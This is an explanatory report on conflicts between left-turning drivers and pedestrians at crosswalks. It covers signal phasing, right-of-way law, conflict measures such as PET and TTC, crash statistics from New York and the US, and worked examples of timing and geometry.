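# Unprotected left turns across pedestrian crosswalks: conflict types and evidence on human drivers and automated vehicles

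## What is an unprotected left turn across a crosswalk?

An unprotected left turn is a left turn without its own signal phase. The driver has to find a gap in oncoming traffic while pedestrians may be crossing the street the driver is entering. Engineers also call this turn "permissive". In a protected left turn, the driver has a green arrow while oncoming cars have a red light and those pedestrians have a raised-hand signal. Directions here assume that traffic keeps to the right.

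### The example intersection

A north–south street crosses an east–west street, with a crosswalk over each of the four legs. A driver heading north on the south leg wants to turn left onto the west leg. The car must first cross the lanes of oncoming southbound traffic, then the crosswalk on the west leg. Most conflicts with pedestrians happen at this second crossing, called the exit crosswalk because it is on the street the car is entering.

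The west leg is 42 feet wide, with two lanes entering the intersection in its southern half and two lanes leaving it in its northern half. The turning car ends up in the northern half. A same-direction pedestrian starts at the southwest corner, on the driver's left, and walks north over the exit crosswalk, the way the driver was heading before the turn. An opposite-direction pedestrian starts at the northwest corner and walks south. At 3.5 feet per second, a standard design speed for walking, the crossing takes 12 seconds. The opposite-direction pedestrian is in the car's lanes for the first six seconds, and the same-direction pedestrian is in them for the last six.

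The driver and pedestrian set off together because of how signals divide up time. US signals follow the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), a rulebook from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). FHWA's *11th Edition of the MUTCD* (2023) is in force with revisions of December 2025, and California's transport department, Caltrans, publishes a version with state amendments. Caltrans' *Chapter 4I. Pedestrian Control Features* (2026) requires a red light for traffic that approaches a crosswalk at roughly a right angle while people on it have Walk or the flashing hand. For the exit crosswalk, that means east–west traffic. But when east–west traffic has red, north–south traffic, which includes the turning driver, normally has green, so the rule does not stop the driver from turning into the crosswalk while people are crossing.

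### Who must yield

According to Caltrans' *Chapter 4A. General* (2026), a driver turning on a circular green must yield to pedestrians lawfully within the crosswalk and to vehicles lawfully in the intersection. A driver turning left must also yield to any oncoming vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard. The same duties apply on a flashing yellow arrow. Even on a green arrow, the driver must yield to anyone lawfully in the crosswalk, such as a slow walker who has not yet reached the curb. New York's signal law, published by the State Senate as *Traffic-control signal indications*, imposes the same duty to pedestrians on circular greens and green arrows, and the Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) impose the same duty to oncoming traffic.

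Pedestrians owe one thing in return. When Walk first lights up, they must let any vehicle already lawfully in the intersection finish its movement.

Under California's *Vehicle Code section 21801*, as reprinted by Public.Law, a driver who has signalled and yielded to oncoming traffic may turn left once it is reasonably safe, and approaching drivers must then yield to the turning car. The turning driver has no such priority over a pedestrian on the exit crosswalk. A driver who takes a gap before checking the crosswalk may have to stop with the back of the car still in the southbound lanes.

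The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), a United Nations treaty, has a somewhat wider rule. Drivers who turn into a road with a pedestrian crossing at its entrance must turn slowly and give way to people using the crossing or about to use it. This covers someone waiting at the curb with a foot raised. It is much more doubtful that such a person is "within" a crosswalk, as the American wording requires.

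### One signal cycle, second by second

The table shows one cycle at the example intersection under different signal regimes. Second 0 is when cars or pedestrians on the north–south street first get a signal to go. The timings are invented, but they meet the manual's minimums: at least 7 seconds of Walk, enough time to finish crossing at 3.5 feet per second, and at least 2 seconds of steady hand before conflicting traffic moves. The table omits yellow and all-red periods.

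| Regime | Driver may turn | Pedestrians may be on the exit crosswalk | The two can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive only | 0–30 | 0–30 | 0–30 |
| Permissive with a 5-second leading pedestrian interval | 5–35 | 0–35 | 5–35 |
| Protected only | 0–12 | 16–46 | never, if both obey |
| Protected-permissive | 0–12 on the green arrow, 16–46 after yielding | 16–46 | 16–46 |

Under permissive-only control, the driver has a circular green for 30 seconds. Walk is on for the first 18 seconds and the flashing hand for the last 12, the time it takes to walk 42 feet at the design speed. The turning car and a pedestrian can meet at any point during the green, though the risk is unlikely to be constant. A queue of southbound cars usually starts moving at second 0 and blocks the turn. If the queue takes eight seconds to pass and the turning car needs three more to reach the crosswalk, the car arrives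 at second 11. By then, opposite-direction pedestrians who left promptly on Walk are out of the car's lanes, but same-direction pedestrians who left at the same time are still in them.

A pedestrian can also still be in the crosswalk when the green ends. Caltrans recommends that engineers consider a walking speed of 2.8 feet per second where older or disabled people routinely cross. At that speed the crossing takes 15 seconds, so a person who steps off the curb just as Walk ends, at second 18, reaches the far side at second 33. The light turns yellow at second 30, and a driver who has been waiting in the middle of the intersection completes the turn once the oncoming cars stop. PEDSAFE's *Left Turn Phasing*, part of a US guide to pedestrian safety measures, mentions drivers "sneaking" through on yellow or all-red at congested intersections.

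The rules on when pedestrians may start crossing vary slightly by state. Under the national rule, nobody may start on the flashing hand. California lets people start during a countdown as long as they finish before it ends, so a brisk walker at 5 feet per second, who needs 8.4 seconds to cross, may lawfully start as late as second 21.

Engineers can also keep the light green for drivers after the pedestrians' crossing time ends. Caltrans describes this for crosswalks so busy that drivers struggle to turn. If the green in the example lasted until second 40, drivers would have ten seconds to turn while a steady hand signaled pedestrians not to start crossing.

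Protected-only control removes the lawful overlap between left turns and the movements they cross. Caltrans' *Chapter 4F. Steady (Stop-and-Go) Operation of Traffic Control Signals* (2026) requires engineers to show red to oncoming through traffic and a steady hand at the exit crosswalk throughout the protected turn. After the turn phase ends, the left-turn lane gets a red arrow and pedestrians get Walk. Conflicts can still occur when pedestrians cross against the hand. According to PEDSAFE, they may do so because traffic on the street they want to cross is stopped at a red light, which makes the street look safe.

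Protected-permissive phasing gives the driver both a protected and a permissive turn in one cycle. For the first 12 seconds, the example driver has the arrow and an empty crosswalk. From second 16, the driver may still turn but has to yield, and the Walk signal has just come on. This leaves the same 30 seconds of overlap between turning drivers and pedestrians as permissive-only phasing. The protected period helps only the drivers who turn during it and the pedestrians they would otherwise have met.

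The flashing yellow arrow displays the permissive part of the cycle but does not remove the overlap with pedestrians. The driver sees a green arrow, then a steady yellow arrow, possibly a short red, and then a yellow arrow that flashes for as long as turning after yielding is allowed. While it flashes, the pedestrian signal may show any indication, including Walk. The arrow's main advantage is that it can prevent the "yellow trap", in which a driver turning left at an ordinary signal sees yellow and assumes that oncoming drivers see it too, when they still have green. A separate arrow can keep flashing until the oncoming light changes, even after the light for the adjacent through lanes has turned red.

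Marnell, Tuss and colleagues note in *Permissive Left-Turn Behavior at the Flashing Yellow Arrow* that the signal has become more common in the United States since the 2009 national manual adopted it. Where it replaces a circular green, the seconds of overlap stay the same. But according to TREC's *Improved Pedestrian Safety at Signalized Intersections Operating the Flashing Yellow Arrow*, a project page from a transport research centre in Portland, Oregon, some places have used it to replace fully protected turns in order to reduce delay. In the example, that change increases the overlap from zero to 30 seconds per cycle.

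A leading pedestrian interval lets pedestrians start crossing before drivers get a green light. It usually lasts three to seven seconds (Iowa State University's Institute for Transportation, 2019). The manual recommends at least three seconds, and long enough for a pedestrian to cross one lane. With a five-second interval, an opposite-direction pedestrian who leaves at once has covered 17.5 of the 21 feet of the car's lanes when the light turns green. A same-direction pedestrian is nearly at the middle of the street, still about to enter the car's path but easier for the driver to see. Anyone who reaches the corner ten seconds later gets no benefit from the head start. Blind pedestrians may also miss it unless the signal makes a sound, because many of them start crossing when they hear the parallel traffic move.

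Fewer seconds of overlap should mean fewer injuries, but only crash data can show whether they do. *A System Level Analysis of Left-Turning Vehicle-Pedestrian Crashes* (2024), a brief from the Mountain-Plains Consortium, a group of US universities, reports protected-only phasing at 20% of the intersections studied, mainly on fast, high-capacity roads. It is the exception because a separate left-turn phase takes green time from every other movement, so Caltrans tells engineers to consider alternatives first. Its grounds for adding one include five left-turn collisions on a single movement within 12 months, drivers repeatedly failing to clear the turn lane in one cycle, and, for new intersections, a threshold based on turning and oncoming vehicles. The list does not include the number of people on the exit crosswalk. A struck pedestrian presumably counts towards the five collisions, and the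 list is open-ended, but an engineer who follows it literally could leave a very busy crosswalk without a protected phase.

### Stop signs, uncontrolled junctions and one-way streets

Many left turns happen at intersections without signals. FHWA's *Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2023) covers intersections with no control, yield signs, stop signs on the minor road, and stop signs on every leg. A left turn at any of these is unprotected. With no Walk signal to set when pedestrians cross, a turning driver can encounter one at any time.

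If the intersection in the example has no traffic lights and the north–south street is the major road, the driver does not have to stop and can turn at speed when the southbound lanes are clear. If the north–south street is the minor road, the driver must stop and wait for a gap in the east–west traffic. The pedestrian at the edge of the west leg needs the same gap, so both tend to move at the same time, as they would when a traffic light releases them together. Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1151* requires drivers to yield to people in a crosswalk where no signal is working, and forbids pedestrians to step out so suddenly that a driver cannot practically yield.

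A driver turning left from a one-way street faces no oncoming traffic. If the example driver's street carried only northbound cars, the driver would still have to watch for the same pedestrians in the exit crosswalk at the same time. A driver turning left from the stem of a T-junction is in much the same position. Studies that pool these turns with ordinary left turns therefore mix drivers who must divide their attention between oncoming traffic and pedestrians with drivers who have only pedestrians to watch.

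Under the national rules, a driver may also stop and then turn left on a circular red from one one-way street into another, unless a sign forbids it. New York's law prohibits the turn by default in cities of a million or more people. For most of the red, the exit crosswalk shows a steady hand, and a conflict is more likely on the near crosswalk, over the leg the driver is leaving. During a leading pedestrian interval, however, the exit crosswalk shows Walk for a few seconds while the driver still has red, so a driver lawfully turning on red crosses it during the pedestrians' head start. Caltrans advises engineers to consider banning turns during the interval.

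### Where people drive on the left

In Japan, Britain, India and Australia, traffic keeps left, so the turn across oncoming traffic is the right turn, and a pedestrian walking in the same direction as the driver was travelling comes from the driver's right. The *Convention on Road Traffic* describes turns according to the side on which traffic keeps, so that one text works in both kinds of country. Most research papers do not. A Japanese study of "left turns" concerns the tight turn around the near corner, which crosses no oncoming traffic, so its findings belong with American work on right turns. An Indian study of right-turn crashes may cover the turn discussed here.

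### Conflicts, PET, TTC and exposure

Crashes at any one crosswalk are rare, so researchers also count traffic conflicts, which are encounters in which two road users come close enough in space and time that a collision is possible. Definitions vary, and *Identification of Failure-Caused Traffic Conflicts in Tracking Systems* lists the lack of a consistent one among the main obstacles to using conflicts in practice. A widely used version appears in a list of definitions from VTTI, Virginia Tech's transport research institute, and requires a risk of collision if both parties' movements "remain unchanged". The same list defines a near-collision more narrowly, as an event in which somebody has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre.

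Post-encroachment time (PET) measures how narrowly two road users missed each other:

PET = time the second road user enters the shared area − time the first one leaves it

The shared area is the part of the crosswalk that both the pedestrian and the car pass over. If the pedestrian leaves it at 10.0 seconds and the car enters at 11.4 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 1.4 seconds. PET is also 1.4 seconds if the car goes first and the pedestrian enters 1.4 seconds after it leaves, although cutting in front of a pedestrian is quite different from passing behind one. Readers can't tell which happened if a study reports PET without the order of passing.

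Time to collision (TTC) is a forecast. Kittelson, a transport consultancy, describes it as the time left before a crash if both parties keep their paths and speeds. For two users whose paths cross:

TTC = the later of the two predicted entry times, provided that both would then be in the shared area together

Suppose a car is 24 feet from the shared area and moving at 12 feet per second, about 8 miles per hour, so it will arrive in 2.0 seconds. A pedestrian will enter the area in 1.5 seconds and leave it in 3.5. Both would be there at once, so the time to collision (TTC) is 2.0 seconds. If the car were 48 feet away instead, it would arrive in 4.0 seconds, half a second after the pedestrian left. TTC would then have no value because the two would not be on course to collide, but the post-encroachment time (PET) would be a very uncomfortable 0.5 seconds if neither changed speed.

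The two measures can also differ in the other direction. If a driver on a collision course brakes hard and then waits six seconds, the TTC will be short and the PET long.

PET also depends on whether software represents a car by its outline or its centre point. Islam, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling the Relationship Between Post Encroachment Time and Signal Timings*, computed PET between vehicles from an hour of drone video of a large Florida intersection. They found 717 pairs that came within one second of each other when they used vehicle outlines, but only 141 when they used centre points. Their data contain no pedestrians, but the same calculation applies at a crosswalk. The centre of a 15-foot car moving at 12 feet per second reaches the crosswalk about 0.6 seconds after the front bumper, so the 1.4-second encounter above would be recorded as 2.0 seconds. Since studies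 count encounters below a cut-off of a few seconds, this choice can determine whether an encounter is counted.

Exposure is the amount of activity that could lead to a crash: miles driven, turns made or pedestrians encountered. If two intersections each have 1,000 left turns and five conflicts in a day, they look equally safe per turn. But if 50 of the turning drivers at one intersection and 500 at the other encountered a pedestrian on the exit crosswalk, the conflict rates per encounter are one in ten and one in a hundred. Miles driven are the easiest of these measures to collect, but the least closely related to the risk of a left-turning driver hitting a pedestrian.

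### Automated vehicles and driver assistance

Much of the newer evidence comes from vehicles with some driving automation, and the level of automation determines whether the data reflect the performance of a human or a system. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 includes warnings and automatic emergency braking, which step in only briefly. At Levels 1 and 2, a system steers, controls speed or does both, while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, so if a car with these features turns left into someone on the exit crosswalk, a human was responsible for watching for that person. At Level 3, the system drives but may ask a human to take over. In this report, "automated vehicle" means one at Level 4, where the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped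 part of a city, and nobody in the car is expected to catch its mistakes. During the left turn, the system must judge the gap in the southbound traffic, notice the person stepping off the northwest corner and decide to wait.

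## How many pedestrians are hurt by left-turning drivers?

In New York City, left-turning drivers killed 108 of the 859 pedestrians and cyclists who died in traffic from 2010 to 2014, or about 13%. Left turns accounted for 19% of deaths and severe injuries combined. Both figures come from the city Department of Transportation's *Don't Cut Corners* (2016). National figures for the United States are much rougher, but the best recent estimate is that about a tenth of injured pedestrians were hit by a driver turning left across their path.

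### New York City's left-turn study

The department calculated its citywide totals by sorting five years of police-reported crashes by what the driver was doing. That dataset did not record which street the driver came from or how wide the streets were, so staff also read 1,105 police reports from 2009 to 2013. All of these reports came from intersections where left-turning drivers had injured at least ten pedestrians or cyclists in those years. Because these intersections make up 0.2% of the city's intersections but account for 6% of its left-turn injuries, the reports describe the worst locations rather than typical ones.

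Left turns accounted for more than twice as many deaths as right turns. They accounted for 19% of deaths and severe injuries combined, compared with 6% for right turns, a ratio of about three to one. Drivers going straight accounted for 55%, and other or unknown movements for the remaining 20%. The three-to-one ratio is described in the study as a difference in "rate", but it compares shares of casualties and doesn't account for how many drivers turned each way. The totals include cyclists, but 86% of the left-turn casualties were pedestrians.

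The people who died in left-turn crashes had a median age of 67, and just over half were 65 or older. The median age was 50 for both right-turn deaths and all other pedestrian and cyclist deaths. The drivers in left-turn crashes had a median age of 38, close to that of drivers in other fatal crashes.

The New York City Department of Transportation suggests that frailty explains the victims' ages, because left turns are faster than right turns and older people are less likely to survive an impact. Frailty could account for the age difference between these deaths and those caused by drivers going straight, since a fast impact can kill anyone and a slow one mostly kills the frail. It accounts less well for the difference from right turns, which are slower than left turns but killed people whose median age was 50. Walking speed may also matter. A pedestrian at the example intersection who walks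 at 2.8 feet per second instead of 3.5 spends 7.5 seconds in the turning car's lanes instead of six. The study gives ages only for deaths. Ages for the injured would help separate the two explanations, because walking speed should affect who gets hit and frailty should affect which of those people die.

Left-turn injuries occurred at about 8,300 intersections, or 18% of the city's intersections according to the study. The 819 intersections with five or more injuries accounted for 31% of the injuries. Four-fifths of the intersections with an injury had signals, and 70% included a one-way street. Many of the drivers may therefore have had no oncoming traffic to watch, so the New York totals include more than turns across oncoming traffic.

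Some street layouts stand out at the worst locations, all of which had signals:

- In 51% of the crashes, the driver was turning from a minor street onto a major one. In 23% it was the other way round, and the rest had no clear major street.
- In 69%, the driver was entering a street at least 60 feet wide.
- 30% happened where two one-way streets meet, a layout found at only 13% of intersections citywide.

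The department attributes this to drivers being able to turn wider and faster when there is no oncoming traffic, which it says wide streets also encourage. That is plausible, but New York's one-way grid includes some of its most crowded sidewalks, and wide streets tend to be busy. Without counts of pedestrians and turning drivers, it is hard to tell whether a layout is more dangerous or just has more people using it.

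Severe left-turn crashes are also more common from October to March, which accounts for 58% of deaths and severe injuries from left turns but 46% of those from other crashes. The study rules out darkness as the cause because only 31% of the left-turn casualties occurred at night, compared with 37% of the others. But those percentages cover the whole year, so the extra winter crashes could still have happened after dark.

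### National figures for the United States

Traffic crashes killed 7,080 pedestrians in the United States in 2024 and injured an estimated 71,635, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. The left-turn estimate comes from a much smaller sample of crashes that federal investigators examined in detail. NHTSA's *Nonmotorist Crashes in the 2024 Crash Investigation Sampling System* (2025) sorts these crashes into 75 possible pedestrian scenarios. The third most common, with 10.5% of pedestrians, is the exit-crosswalk conflict, in which the driver turned left after travelling parallel to the pedestrian's path. In the other four of the five most common scenarios, the driver was going straight.

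That share corresponds to about 5,200 pedestrians in the year, but the estimate is based on 25 investigated cases. The range within two standard errors is about 800 to 9,600 people, so the true share could be as low as a few percent or as high as nearly a fifth. The sample also leaves out anyone whom police recorded as only possibly injured, so it probably misses many low-speed turning crashes.

Larger datasets give steadier numbers but less detail. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, analysed federal crash data from 2019 to 2024 for the Governors Highway Safety Association, with left and right turns pooled. Turning vehicles were involved in more pedestrian crashes than any other type in their breakdown, but only 1.1% of those crashes were fatal. Crashes with vehicles that were not turning were nearly as common, and 11.9% were fatal, probably because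 the vehicles were moving faster. If the two groups were exactly equal in size, turning drivers would account for half of the crashes but only about one in twelve of the deaths. (The text says that turning crashes produced the most "fatalities", but with these percentages it must mean crashes.)

Researchers should be able to count left-turn and right-turn crashes separately, because NHTSA's *2024 FARS/CRSS Coding Manual for Pedestrian Bicyclist Crash Typing* has separate categories for them.

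Turning vehicles were involved in more than 900 of about 5,800 fatal crashes at or near intersections from 2014 to 2018, or roughly 16%. Work Truck's *Size Matters* (2022), a trade magazine article, reports this count from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which again combines left and right turns. The research was mainly about vehicle type, and IIHS's *SUVs, other large vehicles often hit pedestrians while turning* summarises its main finding in the title.

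### Early research, with figures from Canada and Israel

Well before New York's study, Lord, Smiley and Haroun reviewed what was known about these crashes and about how drivers and pedestrians look for each other, in *Pedestrian Accidents with Left-Turning Traffic at Signalized Intersections* (1998). They found very few studies of how pedestrians and turning vehicles interact at signals. They called for researchers to record where drivers look during left turns at different kinds of intersection, by day and by night, and whether pedestrians look for turning cars.

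Their review puts the split between left-turn and right-turn crashes with pedestrians at about 60 to 40. It also lists the left-turn share of all pedestrian crashes at the intersections in six earlier studies:

| Place and year of study | Intersections | Left-turn share of pedestrian crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, 1973 | 32 | 31% |
| Manhattan, 1980 | 45 | 25% |
| United States, 1982 | 1,297 | 22% |
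| United States, 1984 | 62 | 17% |
| Israel, 1984 | 520 | 13% |
| Hamilton, Canada, 1989 | 306 | 32% |

The Israeli share is less than half the Canadian one. The gap could reflect differences in signals, street layout, traffic or the choice of intersections, but the table does not show which. Lord and colleagues give a range of 17% to 32% in their text, which excludes Israel. All six studies are decades old, so they are weaker evidence of the problem's current size than of its long history and its presence outside New York.

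### Why the share depends on the denominator

Left turns account for 13% of pedestrian deaths in the New York data and 19% of deaths and severe injuries combined. The share is higher with injuries included because turning cars are slower than cars going straight, so they injure more people for each one they kill.

Counting only intersection crashes raises the share again. The roughly 900 fatal turning crashes in the IIHS count are about 16% of its intersection total. But Jackson and colleagues list about 24,000 pedestrian deaths for 2015 to 2018 alone, so the same crashes amount to less than 4% of all pedestrian deaths in the period. About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections, including some on interstates, where drivers don't turn left across crosswalks. New York has far more signals and crosswalks than most of the country, so its one-in-eight figure is not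 a good national estimate.

Sources also differ in which deaths they count as "at an intersection". Jackson and colleagues place 1,738 of the 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024 at intersections, or 24.5%, while NHTSA's fact sheet, which uses the same federal database, gives 18%. The fact sheet classifies deaths by where the pedestrian was, and puts 9% in an "other" category that includes crossing islands, bicycle lanes and sidewalks, some of which may have been at intersections. If turning drivers had killed 300 pedestrians at intersections that year, those deaths would be 17% of intersection deaths by the first definition and 24% by the second.

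State records have a similar problem. *Assessing the Role of Intersection Proximity in Pedestrian Crashes* (Hossain and Sun, 2026) covers 3,135 Louisiana pedestrian crashes from 2017 to 2021 that were classed as away from intersections. About half happened within 198 feet of an intersection. Counting even some of these as intersection crashes would change the left-turn share.

### Risk per turn

None of these shares gives the risk of a single left turn. For that, the number of crashes has to be divided by the number of turns. Suppose that left-turning drivers in a city hit 30 pedestrians a year and right-turning drivers hit 20, the 60/40 split in the 1998 review. Left turns cause more crashes in every row of this table, but they are not always riskier:

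| Turns per year | Left-turn crashes per million turns | Right-turn crashes per million turns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million left, 10 million right | 3 | 2 |
| 15 million left, 5 million right | 2 | 4 |
| 6 million left, 16 million right | 5 | 1.25 |

Lord and colleagues write in their conclusion that a pedestrian at a signal is about four times as likely to be hit by a left-turning vehicle as by a right-turning one. Given the 60/40 split between left-turn and right-turn crashes in the last row, this could be true per turn only if right turns were about 2.7 times as common as left turns, and the paper has no turn counts. The claim is probably a slip, because earlier in the paper the factor of four compares left-turning vehicles with vehicles going straight, and comes from the two Manhattan studies.

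Dividing crashes by encounters with pedestrians instead of by turns can change the ranking again. If 10% of left-turning drivers and 5% of right-turning drivers in the first row of the table met a pedestrian, left turns would cause 30 crashes per million encounters and right turns 40. Right turns would then be riskier per encounter, although they are safer per turn.

An early study by Quaye and colleagues (1993) did take the number of pedestrians into account. As Lord and colleagues describe it, the study used the crash records from Hamilton to build models that predict pedestrian crashes with left-turning vehicles. Above 100 pedestrians an hour, T-junctions were generally more dangerous than four-way intersections. Left turns were also more dangerous where drivers faced no oncoming traffic, which is surprising because those drivers have less to watch. Lord later counted traffic conflicts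 at intersections from the same study and found the same pattern.

A possible reason is that, in Lord's observations, drivers who had to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic often turned after most of the pedestrians had finished crossing. Oncoming traffic can therefore make left turns safer for pedestrians on average, even if drivers are no more careful. Pedestrians don't get this benefit when the driver finds a gap early or when they start crossing late.

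The Hamilton result does not come only from busier crosswalks, which makes it somewhat more credible that New York's excess of crashes where two one-way streets meet reflects a real difference in risk. But the result comes from one Canadian city more than thirty years ago, and US national statistics are not sufficient to repeat the calculation. Jackson and colleagues note that the United States has no good national count of miles walked to compare with its count of miles driven. Even a good count of miles walked would not measure how often pedestrians in crosswalks encountered turning cars.

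## How do the car and the pedestrian come into conflict?

A left-turning driver and a pedestrian come into conflict when both reach the same part of the exit crosswalk at about the same time. Whether either can still prevent a collision depends on which curb the pedestrian left, when each set off, and sometimes whether another vehicle blocks the view.

Turning cars are fairly slow. *Analysis of Unprotected Intersection Left-Turn Conflicts based on Naturalistic Driving Data* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) covers nearly 7,000 left turns made in front of radar-equipped vehicles that were going straight through intersections, mostly in Michigan and Ohio. Most of the turning drivers crossed the radar vehicle's path at less than 10 m/s (36 km/h). The exit crosswalk is a few metres further on, so a driver who is still accelerating would reach it slightly faster. The vehicles going straight were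 mostly doing 12 to 20 m/s (43 to 72 km/h).

### Pedestrians who start on Walk

At the example intersection, a same-direction pedestrian spends the first half of the crossing in lanes that the car should never enter. Meanwhile, the driver waits for a gap and mostly watches the southbound cars. In a driving-simulator study, TREC found that drivers spent less time looking at pedestrians as the number of oncoming vehicles rose. When a gap appears, the driver accelerates and may reach the crosswalk just as the pedestrian passes the middle of the street.

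The pedestrian often has the last chance to prevent this collision. A pedestrian can stop within about a step, but a car moving at 27 km/h needs roughly 12 metres if the driver takes one second to react and then brakes firmly, at 6 m/s². However, the pedestrian must first notice the car, which comes from the right, or from behind the right shoulder if the driver turned without stopping.

An opposite-direction pedestrian is in the lanes the car is turning into from the first step. The car approaches from the front left, so this pedestrian can see it more easily but has less time to react. The driver may have checked the crosswalk before setting off, when nobody was on it.

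Heavy traffic can make both collisions harder to avoid. Qi and Guo (2010), in *Development of Pedestrian Safety Based Warrants for Permissive Left-Turn Control*, conclude from earlier research that drivers accept shorter gaps when many cars are waiting to turn left. They add that drivers may speed up to cross fast oncoming traffic and then be unable to stop immediately for a pedestrian. Drivers seem to adjust to the type of oncoming vehicle. Wang and colleagues found that drivers turned more slowly, and with a wider margin, in front of heavy trucks than in front of cars.

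### A worked example

Suppose the driver is standing 14 m from the exit crosswalk and accelerates at a steady 2 m/s². The time to cover a distance d from rest at acceleration a is

t = √(2d/a) = √(2 × 14/2) ≈ 3.7 s

and the speed on arrival is a × t ≈ 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 m/s, slightly faster than the design speed of 3.5 feet per second, covers about 4.5 m in that time.

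Whether the car and the pedestrian meet depends on where the car crosses the crosswalk. The west leg is 12.8 m wide, with lanes of 3.2 m. If the car is 1.8 m wide and enters the lane next to the centre line, it sweeps a strip 2.4 m wide, including 0.3 m on each side for the pedestrian's body. The strip begins 3.6 m from the north curb and 6.8 m from the south curb. If the car is 4.5 m long and keeps accelerating, and the crosswalk is 3 m deep, the car's rear bumper clears the crosswalk at 4.6 s.

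The two meet if the pedestrian is anywhere in the strip between 3.7 and 4.6 s. Measured from the pedestrian's own curb, the dangerous positions at the moment the car sets off run

from (near edge of strip − walking speed × 4.6 s) to (far edge of strip − walking speed × 3.7 s).

For the opposite-direction pedestrian, that is from 3.6 − 5.6 = −2.0 m to 6.0 − 4.5 = 1.5 m. The negative number means the pedestrian is still on the sidewalk, 2 m short of the curb. The table gives the results for both directions and three variations. The last column shows how soon the driver must notice the pedestrian to stop before the crosswalk, assuming the same reaction time and braking as before.

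| Case | Speed at crosswalk | Opposite-direction pedestrian in danger | Same-direction pedestrian in danger | Driver must notice within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car accelerates at 2 m/s², walker at 1.2 m/s | 27 km/h | 2.0 m before the curb to 1.5 m past it | 1.2 to 4.7 m past the curb | 2.2 s |
| Slower walker, 0.85 m/s | 27 km/h | 0.3 m before to 2.8 m past | 2.9 to 6.0 m past | 2.2 s |
| Faster start, 3 m/s² | 33 km/h | 0.9 m before to 2.3 m past | 2.3 to 5.5 m past | 1.5 s |
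| Car already rolling at a steady 25 km/h | 25 km/h | 0.1 m before to 3.6 m past | 3.1 to 6.8 m past | 0.4 s |

In the basic case, more than half of the dangerous positions for an opposite-direction pedestrian are on the sidewalk, so a driver who looks only at the crosswalk before setting off can miss a person who will be in front of the car four seconds later. The last of these pedestrians steps off the curb 1.6 s after the car starts. For the next 0.6 s, the driver can see everyone on a collision course from this side in the street and still stop in time. Same-direction pedestrians in danger are already well out in the street when the car starts, so one look to the left would be enough to find them.

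The slower walker is in danger over a slightly shorter stretch, 3.2 m instead of 3.5 m, but takes 3.7 s to cross it instead of 2.9 s. If drivers set off at random moments, the slower walker is nearly 30% more likely to be in that stretch when they do. This estimate reflects only the geometry, since real drivers don't set off at random and many wait when they see a slow walker.

A faster turn hardly changes the length of the dangerous stretch, but it moves the stretch closer to the car's path because the pedestrian has less time to walk. It also gives the driver less time to notice anyone. The rolling car reaches the crosswalk at a lower speed than the car that starts from rest, but its driver has by far the least time to notice a pedestrian because the car is already at full speed 14 m away.

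### Stopping in the middle of the turn

A driver who notices a pedestrian late may stop in the path of oncoming traffic. *Development of Guidelines for Pedestrian Safety Treatments at Signalized Intersections* (Bonneson, Pratt and Songchitruksa, 2012), a study for the Texas transport department, describes how this can happen even to a driver who judged the gap in traffic correctly, because the gap was only long enough for a turn without a stop.

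Suppose the crosswalk in the example begins 2 m beyond the southbound lanes. A 4.5 m car that stops at the edge of the crosswalk still has its rear 2.5 m in the southbound lane nearest the crosswalk. Suppose also that an oncoming car is 5.5 s away when the driver starts to turn. Texas uses this travel time to set the minimum distance a left-turning driver should be able to see. Without a pedestrian, the turning car clears the southbound lanes with 1.4 s to spare.

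If the driver instead notices a pedestrian just in time to avoid hitting them, 2.2 s after setting off, the turning car starts to brake at 3.2 s. An oncoming car doing 50 km/h is then about 31 m away. If its driver reacts to the braking within a second and brakes just as hard, the oncoming car needs 30 m to stop. At 60 km/h, it is 38 m away and needs 40 m, so the two cars collide at low speed. The pedestrian is unhurt in both cases, but safety now depends on the oncoming driver's attention.

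The turning driver could also keep going and rely on the pedestrian to stop, which shifts the risk from the people in the car to the pedestrian. To avoid this choice, the driver has to check the crosswalk and the sidewalk beside it before taking the gap, and wait for another gap if someone is about to cross.

A driver who stops abruptly can also be hit from behind. Two cars often turn through one long gap, and the second driver may be watching the oncoming traffic and expecting the first car to clear the crosswalk. Bonneson and colleagues count these encounters as "vehicle-based" conflicts, in which drivers brake or swerve and no pedestrian changes course. The other vehicle can be behind the turning car or coming towards it. If the cars collide and no pedestrian is hurt, the crash is not counted in pedestrian crash statistics, although it would not have happened without the pedestrian.

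### Cutting the corner

In a proper left turn, the driver goes almost to the middle of the intersection before turning and crosses the exit crosswalk at nearly a right angle. A driver who cuts the corner starts turning earlier, so the car crosses the crosswalk diagonally, partly in the southern half of the west leg, and straightens out beyond it. Drivers can cut the corner sharply only when no eastbound cars are waiting at the stop line in that half.

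If the car crosses one lane further south, its strip begins 3.6 m from the south curb instead of 6.8 m, which shifts the danger towards same-direction pedestrians. The results for the two directions in the basic example then swap. Same-direction pedestrians are in danger if they are between 2.0 m before the curb and 1.5 m past it when the car sets off, so many of them are still on the sidewalk at that moment. They normally have half a street to cross before reaching the car's path, and may not expect a car so close to their own corner. The shorter route also brings the car to the crosswalk sooner, but this calculation does not include that effect.

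The diagonal path also enlarges the area. A strip of width w that crosses a crosswalk of depth D at an angle θ away from straight ahead covers this much of the crosswalk's length:

w/cos θ + D × tan θ

A car that sweeps a strip 2.4 m wide over a crosswalk 3 m deep covers 2.4 m of the crosswalk's length if it drives straight across. If it crosses at an angle 30 degrees from straight, it covers about 4.5 m, though a pedestrian walking in a straight line crosses only part of that.

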